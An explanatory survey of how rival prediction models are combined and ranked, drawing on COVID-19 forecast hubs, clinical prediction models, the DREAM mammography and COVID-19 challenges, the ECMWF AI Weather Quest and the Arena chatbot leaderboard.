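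Fox and colleagues had more success with selection, though they used a different comparison, random sets of the same size. Sets whose members had done best together in the past beat the random sets 88% of the time, compared with 63% for sets of the models with the best individual records. But the best set of four did only about as well as the hub's published ensemble, so selection reduced the number of models needed without improving on the full pool's accuracy.

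Weighting models can still help in some settings. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.* reports that an ensemble weighted by past performance came second among 29 entries in the 2017/18 season, behind an ensemble of human judgements. Cramer and colleagues also found that more complex combinations brought modest gains but performed less consistently. For a hub without a long record of stable models, Becker and colleagues recommend an unweighted median of about four to six models. Their evidence covers one year in the countries with the most participation, and the pool had no near-identical or clearly poor models. A hub that attracted either kind might have to be more selective.

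### Australia's three models

Australia had too few teams for an open hub of this size. Its government paid a small consortium, in which four teams forecast daily cases for the eight states and territories. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ensemble contained 3.03 models on average between July 2020 and December 2022.

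With so few models, one bad forecast could make the combined forecast much worse. Every week the teams reviewed one another's forecasts and jointly decided which to include. The most common reason for excluding a version of a model was that its recent forecasts had been badly biased in one direction. Each team had equal weight, and a team that submitted several versions of its model divided its weight among them, so it could not gain influence by submitting near-copies.

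The ensemble was the best or second-best forecast 67% of the time and in the top three 99% of the time. But it was usually ranked against only three models, so chance alone would have put it in the top two half the time and in the top three 75% of the time. On days with at least one case, the statistical model from Monash University was typically as good as the ensemble. As in the United States, the ensemble mainly protected officials from relying on the wrong model, since no single model led throughout.

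The small group could explain to officials why a forecast looked the way it did, because its members knew how every model worked. The open hubs often had only short descriptions of the models. Australia's experience can't show whether a fourth model would have helped, because all four teams contributed at the same time for only a few months around the first Omicron wave, which was also the hardest period to forecast.

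### Turning points and new variants

All three ensembles did worst when the epidemic changed direction. In the United States, the models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Europe, the models differed widely in how well they allowed for new variants. This widened the ensemble's intervals, which at least showed users that the forecast was uncertain.

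Australia's ensemble gave less warning when the Omicron BA.1 variant arrived around the end of 2021. It first predicted too few cases and then too many, its uncertainty ranges were too narrow throughout, and it put the peak one to two weeks too late. Vaccines protected less well against the new variant than the simulations assumed, the share of infections detected by tests was changing rapidly, and school holidays reduced contact between people. Two teams changed their assumptions about immunity and testing and refitted their models to the same case counts, but other parameters shifted to compensate, and the predicted peaks were still too large and too late.

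The shared mistake came from the data. Of the 28 models in the US evaluation, 24 used reported cases as an input, and two of the other four were the hub's own baseline and ensemble. If a new variant has not yet affected the case counts, no analysis of them can reveal it, and every team is likely to forecast a continuation of the old trend. Averaging does little to help because a turning point is, in Eckhardt and Lee's terms, an input that is hard for everyone.

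In Australia, new information improved the forecasts when adding more models probably would not have. On 11 June 2022 the consortium reported that cases would fall in every state and territory. Five days later it received genetic data from New South Wales, which showed how much faster the BA.5 variant was spreading than its predecessors. The teams with simulation models added this advantage to their models, and the next forecasts predicted a rise everywhere, although reported cases were not yet rising. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July.

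How forecasts are combined also matters when teams disagree about whether the trend is about to change direction. Suppose one team expects 90 to 110 cases and another expects 190 to 210. Averaging their quantiles gives 140 to 160, a range that neither team considers likely. Australia instead pooled simulated epidemics from all its teams, which preserves both possibilities.

### What made combination possible

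The hubs could combine forecasts because every team predicted the same quantity, for the same places and dates, in the same format. Averaging one team's forecast of infections with another's forecast of hospital admissions would be meaningless. Fixing the format in advance also left a dated public record, so no team could later claim to have predicted something it hadn't.

The outcomes arrived within weeks, but the counts were not always reliable. States sometimes reported a backlog of deaths all at once, and corrections occasionally produced a negative weekly count. Without rules for handling these problems, teams could dispute the counts used to score their forecasts. The US hub named one data source in advance as the standard for scoring deaths, and its evaluators left out the negative counts. Sherratt and colleagues excluded forecasts made around any count that later changed by more than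 5%.

It also helped that the organisers had no model to sell. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, in September 2021 the US hub dropped forecasts of cases more than one week ahead and of hospital admissions more than 14 days ahead from its main ensemble, because scores showed they were unreliable. A company whose income depended on those forecasts would have had a reason to keep them. The organisers were not completely independent, since the best single model, UMass-MechBayes, came from their own university, judging by its name. But an unweighted median gave that model no more influence than any other, and anyone could download the forecasts and check the scores.

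## Medical prediction models built in parallel for COVID-19 and mammography

While teams were sending predictions in an agreed format to the COVID-19 forecast hubs, hundreds of research groups built models for individual patients without any such agreement. A *clinical prediction model* takes facts about a person, such as age, oxygen level and blood results, and estimates the chance that the person has a disease or will become seriously ill. A hospital might use one to decide whom to admit when beds are short.

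### From 31 models to hundreds

An international group of researchers tracked the COVID-19 models in a *living review*, which they updated as new studies appeared. The first version, in spring 2020, covered 31 models. The first update, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), searched the literature up to 7 April 2020 and counted 66. A notice in the medical journal *BMJ*, *Update to living systematic review on prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis* (2021), gave 232 in February 2021. The fourth and final update searched the literature up to that same month and counted 731.

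Of the 731 entries in the final update, 225 are tests of existing prognostic models on other patients. The rest are 125 diagnostic models and 381 new prognostic models.

Nobody could have averaged most of these models the way the hubs averaged forecasts. Of the 593 prognostic entries for people already diagnosed, fewer than half predicted death. Others predicted intensive care, ventilation, length of stay or a combination of outcomes, and 65% had no stated time horizon. More than two thirds of the new models were published without their underlying equation. The groups were also less independent than their number suggests, because some hospitals gave data to several studies and the reviewers could not tell how far the datasets overlapped. The work was fragmented, and Wynants and colleagues complain of hundreds of similar models and very few independent studies that compare them on the same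 data.

### What "high risk of bias" means

The reviewers rated every entry with PROBAST, a checklist that covers the choice of patients, the predictors, the outcome and the statistical analysis. A high risk of bias means the model will probably do worse on new patients than reported. Of the 606 prognostic entries, 545 (90%) had a high risk of bias. Only seven of the 381 new models had a low risk.

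One flaw in several early studies was to leave out patients who were still ill when the study ended. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients, and when the researchers stop collecting data, 10 have died, 30 have gone home and 60 are still in hospital. If the researchers drop the 60, the death rate in their data is 25%. If six of the 60 later die, the real rate is 16%. Dropping these patients may also make prediction look easier than it is, because the remaining patients all died or recovered quickly.

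The usual measure of how well such a model separates patients is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which many medical papers call the C statistic. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two patients who died had predicted risks of 60% and 30%, and three survivors had 40%, 20% and 10%, the model ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 0.83.

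Xie and colleagues were among the model builders who left out patients who were still ill. Their Chinese model predicts death from age, oxygen saturation and two blood measurements. It was built on data from 299 patients, 155 of whom had died, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on 130 patients from another Chinese centre. Two years later, *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (de Jong, Rousset and colleagues, 2022) tested it and seven others on patients from many countries, and its average AUROC was no higher than 0.77. That is still useful, and the final review includes Xie's model among eight that deserve further testing because it did adequately in a sound study at a British hospital. So the rating is a warning about the published accuracy and doesn't prove that the model is bad.

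Overall, the most common problem was too little data, which affected 67% of the prognostic entries. Two models from spring 2020 predicted long hospital stays from the records of 26 patients.

### How 144 models became four

In *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024) wanted to know which of the models would work in poorer countries. They started from the review's fourth update, giving its total as 784 candidate models instead of the published 731. They found 144 that predicted death or admission to intensive care for hospital patients with COVID-19, and planned to test them on records that hospitals in India and eight African countries had sent to the World Health Organization.

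| Step | Models removed | Models left |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible models | | 144 |
| High risk of bias in the choice of patients or predictors | 35 | 109 |
| Predictors missing from the hospitals' records | 94 | 15 |
| Incomplete description, even after an email to the authors | 11 | 4 |

The main obstacle was missing data, not bias. Most of the models needed information, such as blood tests or scans, that the records did not contain or that was missing for more than 80% of patients. Such a model could be excellent but still useless to these hospitals. The bias filter was also lenient, since it did not cover the statistical analysis, where all four remaining models had a high risk of bias.

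The four models were quite good at ranking the 11,338 patients by risk. The three that predicted death had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.84. Their *calibration*, meaning how well the predicted probabilities matched what happened, was poor. The model with the highest AUROC, by Zhang and colleagues, was the worst calibrated. About 4.4 times as many patients died as it had predicted. Its builders had data on only 30 deaths, all in China in February 2020.

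A model can have a high AUROC but be badly calibrated, because the AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Dividing every predicted risk by four, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged. A doctor with one free bed and two patients could still use such a model to choose between them, but a hospital that admits everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would turn away many people it should have admitted.

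De Jong and colleagues had more data, from 46,914 patients in 18 countries, and found similar problems. The eight models' average AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. The best was the 4C Mortality Score, built on data from patients in 260 British hospitals. On average, 29% fewer patients died than it predicted. In a new setting, deaths could plausibly range from about a fifth to more than twice the number predicted.

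A model by Wang and colleagues, which uses only age, high blood pressure and heart disease, appears in both studies. In the 2022 data, 35% fewer patients died than it predicted, but in the 2024 data an estimated 32% more died than predicted, with a wide margin of error. Rescaling a model's probabilities to fit local patients can correct such errors but requires local records of who died.

Even with a study this large, De Jong and colleagues couldn't compare all eight models directly, because no single dataset contained all the models' predictors. They had to estimate statistically how each model would have performed in each country.

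### The DREAM mammography challenge

The DREAM Challenges, a series of open competitions in biomedical research, avoid this problem by giving every team the same task and scoring all entries on the same hidden data. In the mammography challenge of 2016 and 2017, teams wrote programs that used a screening mammogram (a breast X-ray) to estimate whether a woman would be diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 1,100 people in 126 teams from 44 countries took part, and that 31 teams entered the final test.

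The organisers tested the teams' programs on images the teams never saw. Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US health provider, supplied 144,231 examinations of 85,580 women, 952 of whom had cancer. The organisers kept these images on a secure system, and teams submitted programs to run there. The organisers used half of the data for training, a fifth for a public leaderboard and the rest for the final test. Each team could have at most nine submissions scored on the leaderboard, which limited how far it could tune its program to the leaderboard data. The Karolinska Institute in Sweden supplied another 166,578 examinations, which the organisers used only for testing.

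Most entries performed poorly. The median AUROC in Washington was 0.611, while the best program reached 0.858. The organisers then invited the eight best teams to improve their programs together, and built an ensemble by training a simple statistical model to weight the programs' scores. A second version also used the radiologist's decision on whether to recall the woman for more tests.

Schaffter and colleagues compared programs with radiologists by setting each program's threshold to match the radiologists' *sensitivity*, the share of cancers found. They then compared *specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom a reader correctly clears. The table also includes a later test of the same ensemble at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), from *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* (Hsu, Hippe and colleagues, 2022).

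| | Washington | Sweden, first reader | UCLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the radiologists | 85.9% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Specificity at that sensitivity: | | | |
| Best single program | 66.3% | 88.0% | 65.1% |
| Ensemble | 76.1% | 92.5% | 69.7% |
| Radiologist | 90.5% | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Ensemble with radiologist | 92.0% | 98.5% | 92.5% |

Neither the ensemble alone nor any single program matched the radiologists anywhere. Of every 1,000 women without cancer in Washington, the radiologists recalled 95, the ensemble would have recalled 239, and the best single program would have recalled 337. The ensemble and the radiologist together would have recalled only 80. The combination's weights came from training data, so it could rely mostly on the radiologist and still use what the programs added.

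Schaffter and colleagues estimate that this improvement could spare more than half a million American women a year from unnecessary further tests. The estimate assumes that radiologists would make the same decisions after seeing the programs' scores. The study couldn't test this because it combined the scores with decisions that radiologists had already made.

In Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram and agree on a decision. Together they found 83.9% of cancers with a specificity of 98.5%. Adding the ensemble gave a specificity of 98.1%, which was no improvement. Schaffter and colleagues suggest that the ensemble gave the pair too little weight because it had learned its weights from radiologists working alone. The second radiologist may also have already caught most of the errors that the ensemble could have corrected.

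The ensemble's lead over the best single program in Washington (an AUROC of 0.895 against 0.858) overstates the benefit of combining programs, because the teams kept improving their programs after the competition and one of them overtook the earlier winner. The UCLA test is a cleaner comparison because Hsu and colleagues ran the ensemble's 11 component programs individually as well as together. The ensemble scored 0.852 in that test, and the best single program 0.828.

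### The same ensemble in Los Angeles

The women in the Washington and Swedish data were mostly white. Hsu and colleagues tested the ensemble on 37,317 examinations from a more diverse population. White women accounted for about 59% of the examinations with recorded ethnicity. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.852, lower than in Washington (0.895) or Sweden (0.923). With its threshold set to match the radiologists' specificity, it found only 54.7% of cancers, while the radiologists found 82.6%. Combining it with the radiologist's decision no longer helped, as sensitivity and specificity were both slightly lower than the radiologist's alone, though the differences could be due to chance.

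The difference between the radiologists and the combination was much larger among women who had already had breast cancer, who made up about 6% of the examinations. The radiologists found 85.0% of cancers in this group, while the combination found 59.6%. The combination's specificity was also lower, at 80.3% against 94.5%. Scars from earlier surgery can look like cancer on a mammogram, and the public datasets that most of the teams used for training usually left these women out. Combining 11 programs from six teams did not make up for this gap in the data, which most of them shared.

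The combination also had lower specificity than the radiologists for Hispanic women (89.4% versus 92.6%), which means 106 false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer instead of 74. Hsu and colleagues describe the subgroup analysis as exploratory, and with so many groups some differences will appear by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the result in women with previous cancers, because the difference is large and has a plausible cause.

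### Seven groups with one dataset

*Developing an ensemble machine learning study* shows more directly how similar separately built medical models can be. In it, Fanizzi, Fadda and colleagues (2024) had seven Italian research groups each build a model to tell whether a lung tumour had started in the lung or spread from elsewhere. The groups all used measurements from the same 535 patients' scans, but each chose its own software, method and way of selecting measurements.

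The seven models' scores were highly correlated despite these differences. Some of this correlation comes from the models getting the same answers right, but it still suggests that the shared data mattered more than the choice of method.

The ensemble predicted probabilities better than any of the seven models, but it was only slightly more accurate than a rule that always answered that the tumour had started in the lung. That rule would have been correct for 81 of the 107 test patients, or about 76%. The ensemble was correct for about 78%, a difference of about two patients.

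### Two questions in the COVID-19 challenge

*A Continuously Benchmarked and Crowdsourced Challenge for Rapid Development and Evaluation* (Yan, Schaffter and colleagues, 2021) describes a later DREAM challenge that used health records from the University of Washington. Teams had to predict who would test positive for COVID-19, and which patients who tested positive outside hospital would need a hospital bed within 21 days. Of 90 registered teams, 26 submitted working models. Again, teams submitted programs without seeing the records, but this time the organisers kept adding new patients' records.

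Yan and colleagues then built an ensemble for each question and tested it on people who had taken a COVID-19 test between late January and March 2021. They reported a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. *Precision* is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and this measure averages it over different thresholds. It is useful when the outcome is rare, because a model can then have a good AUROC even though most of its alarms are false.

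| | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test: ensemble of ten | 0.714 | 0.106 |
| Positive test: best single model | 0.699 | 0.112 |
| Hospital admission: ensemble of seven | 0.740 | 0.286 |
| Hospital admission: best single model | 0.772 | 0.193 |

The ensemble won on the first question and lost on the second when judged by AUROC, but the other measure reversed both results. An organiser who had chosen only one measure beforehand would have reached opposite conclusions on both questions depending on which one they chose.

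The result on hospital admission is also very uncertain, because only 16 of the 208 patients were admitted. The AUROC compares each of these 16 with each of the other 192, which gives 3,072 pairs, and the single model's lead of 0.032 amounts to about 98 of them. The ensemble would have closed the gap if it had ranked just one admitted patient above about 98 more of those who were not admitted. It also had few examples from which to learn its weights, because the earlier data contained only 170 admissions in total.

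Teams could tune their models to the challenge's leaderboard by submitting repeatedly, a problem the mammography organisers had tried to limit. In the first four weeks of the hospital question, the best AUROC was 0.982, but the dataset was small and the leading team had submitted repeatedly, so its model may have fitted the quirks of those patients. The best score on later versions of the data was 0.804. Models for the first question also did worse on later patients. The best had an AUROC of 0.776 on patients tested up to January 2021, but no single model exceeded 0.699 on those tested in the following two months.

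### What a hospital or regulator can compare

By March 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 240 AI products for radiology, including 11 that assess breast lesions on mammograms, according to Hsu and colleagues. Clearance allows a company to sell a product but does not show how it compares with rival products. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2020 study that compared three commercial mammography programs on the same European women. One was clearly better than the other two and outperformed human readers. But the study gave few details of the programs or their training data, so it is hard to know whether the best program would do as well elsewhere. The products may also have changed since.

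Without such a test, a hospital has only the accuracy figures that each company publishes, and these aren't comparable if they come from different patients. The winning program in the mammography challenge had an AUROC of 0.858 in Washington and 0.903 in Sweden. That difference, for one unchanged program, is larger than the ensemble's advantage over it in either place. Schaffter and colleagues think that cancers were easier to detect in the Swedish data because women there went longer between screenings. A company that tested its product in Sweden could therefore look better than a rival that tested an equally good product in the United States.

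The order of the programs changed much less than their scores. Schaffter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the top 20 programs' AUROCs in Washington and Sweden. This suggests that a regulator could run one central test on hidden data and get a ranking that is roughly valid elsewhere. The ranking would be less reliable for choosing between products with similar scores, or for particular groups of patients. In the COVID-19 challenge, for example, the third-placed team's model did better than the second-placed team's for white patients.

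A hospital still has to find out how accurate the chosen product is on its own patients. The *living review* website recommends checking a model on recent local data before using it. The hospital can check predicted probabilities by comparing the number of deaths with the number predicted, and can rescale the model if necessary.

Local data are much less useful for choosing between several mammography products. At UCLA, about six examinations in 1,000 were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year, so a hospital's test set of 10,000 examinations would include about 60 cancers. With so few, a measured sensitivity of around 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. When thresholds were set to match the radiologists' specificity, the sensitivities of the 11 programs at UCLA ranged only from 40.1% to 52.7%. A hospital could therefore struggle to tell the best program from the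 worst, and would be even less likely to notice a problem that affects only one group of women.

A hospital cannot tell whether a second product would catch the cancers that the first one misses unless someone runs both on the same examinations and compares the results case by case.

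## A real-time contest between AI weather forecasters

Weather forecasters can compare rival systems on the same cases every week because the actual weather is soon known. In August 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) opened the AI Weather Quest, a contest for machine-learning forecasts. As in the epidemic hubs, every team predicts the same quantities in the same format. But the hubs were mainly meant to produce a combined forecast, whereas the Quest ranks the teams, which makes it a case of competitive selection.

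Each week, teams forecast temperature and precipitation over land, and sea-level air pressure over the whole globe, for days 19 to 25 ("week three"), days 26 to 32 ("week four") or both. Forecasts at this range are difficult because today's atmospheric conditions are of little use for predicting weather that far ahead, while slow influences such as ocean temperatures, which guide seasonal forecasts, still have only a weak effect.

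### Forecasts made before the weather happens

In *prospective evaluation*, forecasters submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Nobody can train a model on the answers, or try many versions on the test and submit the one that scored best by chance, which is a way to game some public leaderboards. Teams in the Quest see new scores every Friday and may change their models in response, but the changed models are then scored on new weather.

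When a model is tested on past weather, it is harder to ensure that it hasn't already trained on the test data. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that ECMWF built for this range. The model learned to predict the weather one day ahead from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. To reach week four, it uses each day's prediction as the starting point for the next. Random noise makes every run different, and the forecast probability of an outcome is the share of runs in which it occurs.

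Schloer and colleagues left 2007 to 2011 out of the training data and tested the model on those years. Its forecasts were about as good as those of ECMWF's physics-based model, and each run used about 200 times less energy. But the training data included the years on both sides of the gap, so the model may have learned something about the climate in between. The Quest avoided this problem because its forecasts were made in real time, but it included only 29 weekly forecasts, compared with 300 starting dates in the test on past years. A version of AIFS-SUBS trained only on ERA5 scored slightly better than the physics-based model in the Quest, and Schloer and colleagues describe the two as comparable.

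### The ranked probability skill score

For every place and time of year, the organisers divide the past 20 years of weather into five equally common bins, from coldest to warmest or driest to wettest. Teams give a probability for each bin. The *ranked probability score* (RPS) works with running totals. If *F*ₖ is the forecast probability that the weather will fall in one of the lowest *k* bins, and *O*ₖ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, then

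RPS = (*F*₁ − *O*₁)² + (*F*₂ − *O*₂)² + … + (*F*₅ − *O*₅)².

Because of the running totals, missing by one bin costs less than missing by three. The comparison is with *climatology*, a forecast that always gives each bin 20%. The *ranked probability skill score* (RPSS) is

RPSS = 1 − RPS of the forecast / RPS of climatology,

where each RPS is a total over all places and weeks, weighted by area. A perfect forecast scores 1. Zero means that the forecast was no better than climatology, and a negative score means that it was worse.

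Suppose a forecast leans towards warm weather, and the temperature then falls in the fourth bin.

| | Coldest | Cool | Middle | Warm | Warmest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Running total, forecast | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Running total, climatology | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Running total, outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The forecast's RPS is 0.01 + 0.0625 + 0.2025 + 0.09 = 0.365, and climatology's is 0.6, so the skill score is 1 − 0.365/0.6 = 0.39. If the temperature had fallen in the coldest bin, the skill score would have been −0.47.

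Good and bad results largely cancel over many forecasts. If these probabilities were exactly right, the long-run score would be only about 0.08, even though the warmest bin is three times as likely as the coldest. Scores of 0.05 or 0.1 in the Quest are therefore respectable.

Very bad scores are easier to get. A forecast that always put all its probability on the driest bin would score about −1.5. The Kenyan team Fahamu ran a free ECMWF model designed for forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, and some of its temperature and pressure forecasts beat climatology. But ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025) lists scores between −1.0 and −1.5 for the team's week-three precipitation forecasts, which suggests a large systematic error.

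### The first year's results

Each season has 13 weekly forecasts. Only teams that forecast all three variables throughout the season appear in the overall ranking. The table combines counts from ECMWF and from *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026).

| | Autumn 2025 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 35 | 37 |
| Models | 60 | 66 |
| Teams in the overall ranking | 13 | 18 |
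| Teams above climatology in both weeks three and four | 5 | 7 |

The number of teams and models that scored above climatology kept growing in later seasons, and ECMWF had counted more than 45 teams by the end of the first year.

MicroDuet won both of these seasons. Its team, MicroEnsemble, has members from Microsoft, Harvard and several other institutions. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works. In autumn, MicroDuet came first for every variable in both forecast weeks. It also beat a combined forecast from the physical models of six weather agencies, including ECMWF.

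On precipitation, all six agencies scored below zero individually, but their combined forecast scored above zero. Because the RPS adds up squared errors, six forecasts that err in different directions can each score worse than climatology while their average scores better. MicroDuet scored 0.06 to 0.07, about twice the combined forecast's score in week three and three times its score in week four. In winter, MicroDuet was the only entry to beat the combined forecast on all three variables.

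ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* page listed CMAandFDU (a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University), SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the top scorers in spring, but not MicroEnsemble. After the summer season, ECMWF invited CMAandFDU, MicroEnsemble and the European team CLINT to present at its annual awards webinar. All three probably did well at some point in the year, but an invitation doesn't establish where a team ranked. In winter, for example, ECMWF had invited its own AIFS team for having the best purely data-driven model.

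### Inside the winning entry

MicroDuet is itself an ensemble. It draws on two forecasts, both of which start from about 100 runs of ECMWF's physical model.

One of them applies a method that Guan and colleagues call *probabilistic bias correction*, which makes two corrections and averages the results. One correction removes recurring errors. If ECMWF's past forecasts for a place and season gave the driest bin a 30% probability on average, but the weather fell in that bin only 20% of the time, the method subtracts ten percentage points from the new forecast. The other correction uses past data to weight the ECMWF forecast, recent weather and climatology.

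The other forecast first passes the ECMWF runs through PoET, a neural network that adjusts each run based on all the others, and then applies the same bias correction.

For each variable, the team used data from 2024 to test each forecast alone and an equal average of the two. The average did best only for temperature. For precipitation the team used the forecast without PoET, and for pressure the one with it. The combination that the Quest selected was therefore built partly by choosing one forecast over the other.

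Everything in MicroDuet depends on one physical model, so its success is not evidence that a pool of independent models does best. The six agencies' models are more independent, and their combined forecast lost to MicroDuet. Correcting one good model thoroughly improved the forecast more than adding five others with only the usual corrections. Applying the new method to all six models before combining them might do better than either approach, but no entry in the contest did this.

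Correction may also explain much of MicroDuet's lead over the AI models. When Guan and colleagues applied their correction method to AIFS-SUBS forecasts for 2025, the forecasts' average skill doubled from 0.03 to 0.06.

### Rivals with the same inputs

In winter, a one-person team called LP came second in week three and third in week four. Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center in China also started from ECMWF's forecasts, and trained no model at all. He calculated two sets of probabilities, one relative to what ECMWF's model usually predicts for the season and one relative to the weather that usually occurs, and blended them. For temperature and pressure, he also subtracted the model's average error over the previous few weeks. ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026) gives the scores of his model, LPM:

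| | LPM, week three | ECMWF, week three | LPM, week four | ECMWF, week four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Precipitation | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

LPM's average score across the variables was 0.067 in week three, compared with 0.044 for ECMWF's physical model. The largest gain came from precipitation, where Lu made no correction for recent errors. For pressure, his method did worse than the forecasts he started from.

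Other teams relied on ECMWF in different ways. CMAandFDU's FengshunHybrid combined the team's AI models with ECMWF's physical model. About half of the ranked models used no physical forecasts, but many of them were trained on ECMWF's ERA5 dataset. Over the first two seasons, the best of these purely data-driven models was significantly better than ECMWF's physical model only for precipitation. Because many teams relied on ECMWF, the contest had fewer independent sources of information than teams. A serious fault in ECMWF's forecasts could damage several of the leading entries at once.

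ECMWF also runs the contest, enters its own models and scores everyone against an early version of ERA5. If ERA5 is wrong about rainfall in some region, a model that has learned the same error will score better than one that predicts the real rainfall. Talib, who works on the contest at ECMWF, also co-wrote the paper on MicroDuet, and members of the MicroEnsemble and CMAandFDU teams sit on the contest's advisory board.

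ECMWF publishes its scoring programs and, after each season, all the forecasts. This gives some protection against bias because outsiders can check the results. Exact checks are still difficult. The winning team reports on ECMWF's *MicroEnsemble* page that it could not reproduce the official data used for scoring.

The first year's leaderboard did not include an average of the AI entries' forecasts, so it could not show whether combining rival teams' models would have beaten the winner. ECMWF plans to add such an average as a benchmark in winter 2026–27, as an advisory board member suggested, according to its *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026).

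### How much one season shows

The autumn ranking was a good guide to winter, when MicroEnsemble won again and CMAandFDU, second in autumn, again scored above climatology. It was a poorer guide to spring. MicroEnsemble reports that it submitted "sub-optimal forecasts" that season because of a problem with its input data, but does not report how much this lowered its scores. A test on stored data would probably have missed the problem. Prospective evaluation tests the whole operation that a user depends on, including the data supply and the people who have to submit on time.

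Early leads can also disappear. CLINT led the first spring leaderboard for week three but was not among the top scorers ECMWF named at the end of the season.

Thirteen weeks are too few to establish small differences between models. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of beating another each week. If the weeks are independent, the better model will still lose most of the 13 weeks in about 23% of seasons. In a test that counts only weekly wins, a model needs at least 11 wins out of 13 to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level, and the better model would do that in only about 6% of seasons. It would take about 194 weeks, or nearly four years, to have an 80% chance of detecting its advantage.

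Tests that also use the size of each win need fewer weeks of data, but results from neighbouring weeks are not fully independent, because weather patterns can last for several weeks. The forecasts cover about 29,000 grid points, but these are not fully independent either, because a single weather system affects many of them at once.

When Talib and colleagues pooled the 26 weeks of autumn and winter, MicroDuet was significantly better than ECMWF's physical model for all three variables in both forecast weeks. Its lead over that model is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the test did not compare MicroDuet with the runner-up.

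The ranking also favours teams with several entries. Each team can enter up to three models, and ECMWF ranks the team by its best one, so a team with three models has more chances of a lucky season than a team with one. The advantage is small if the three models are nearly the same.

Scores from different seasons are hard to compare because some periods are easier to forecast, so a team's score can rise even if its model hasn't improved. ECMWF found that forecast skill was especially high during an El Niño–Southern Oscillation event (a shift in Pacific Ocean temperatures that affects weather worldwide) and during recent heatwaves.

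After the autumn season, ECMWF attributed the growing number of models that scored above climatology to model development. But its August 2026 analysis found that much of the year's growth came from new models. Among models that had taken part in at least 80% of weeks, the number above climatology stayed fairly stable. The contest seems to have increased the number of useful models more by attracting new ones than by getting established ones to improve.

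## Public leaderboards that rank language models

The AI Weather Quest scores each forecast against the weather that follows. A chatbot's cover letter can't be scored this way, so the best-known ranking of language models relies on users' opinions. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. A user types a request, reads answers from two models without seeing their names, and votes for the better one. By September 2025 the site had collected over 3.5 million votes on more than 400 models, according to Contrary Research.

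### How votes become a score

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks sports teams. It gives every model a score, and the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. If model A leads model B by *d* points, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

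A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead means 51.4%. A computer finds the scores that make users' actual votes most probable.

The method can rank models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200 and should beat it 76% of the time. This works only if preferences are consistent in this way, chains of comparisons link all the models, and the votes fairly reflect how good each model is.

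Models near the top often have almost the same score. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM on an older set of 57,477 Arena votes. Removing two of those votes changed which version of OpenAI's GPT-4 came first. This means the two versions were practically tied, though the researchers had searched for the most influential votes, and removing any other two might not have changed the ranking. To make ties visible, Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each model. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole margin of error lies above the model's own, and the worst is calculated similarly.

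### What one score hides

Suppose half of Arena's users are programmers, who prefer model A to model B 80% of the time, and the other half are writers, who prefer A only 30% of the time. A wins 55% of the votes and leads by 35 points, although it is the wrong choice for most writers. If programmers make up only 30% of users, A wins 45% of the votes and B leads by 35 points, even though neither model has changed.

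The mix of requests on Arena changes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it converts into comparisons partway through. The requests in these chats are harder and more often about programming. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for each bias, so that the scores exclude its estimated effect.

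Since November 2025, Arena has also published separate rankings for eight occupational fields and for expert-level requests. These are more useful to a buyer with a particular task, but they rest on fewer votes. Only 5.5% of requests count as expert-level, so if each vote were equally informative, the margins of error in the expert ranking would be about four times as wide as in the full one. Arena reports that expert requests separate the models more sharply, which partly makes up for the smaller number of votes.

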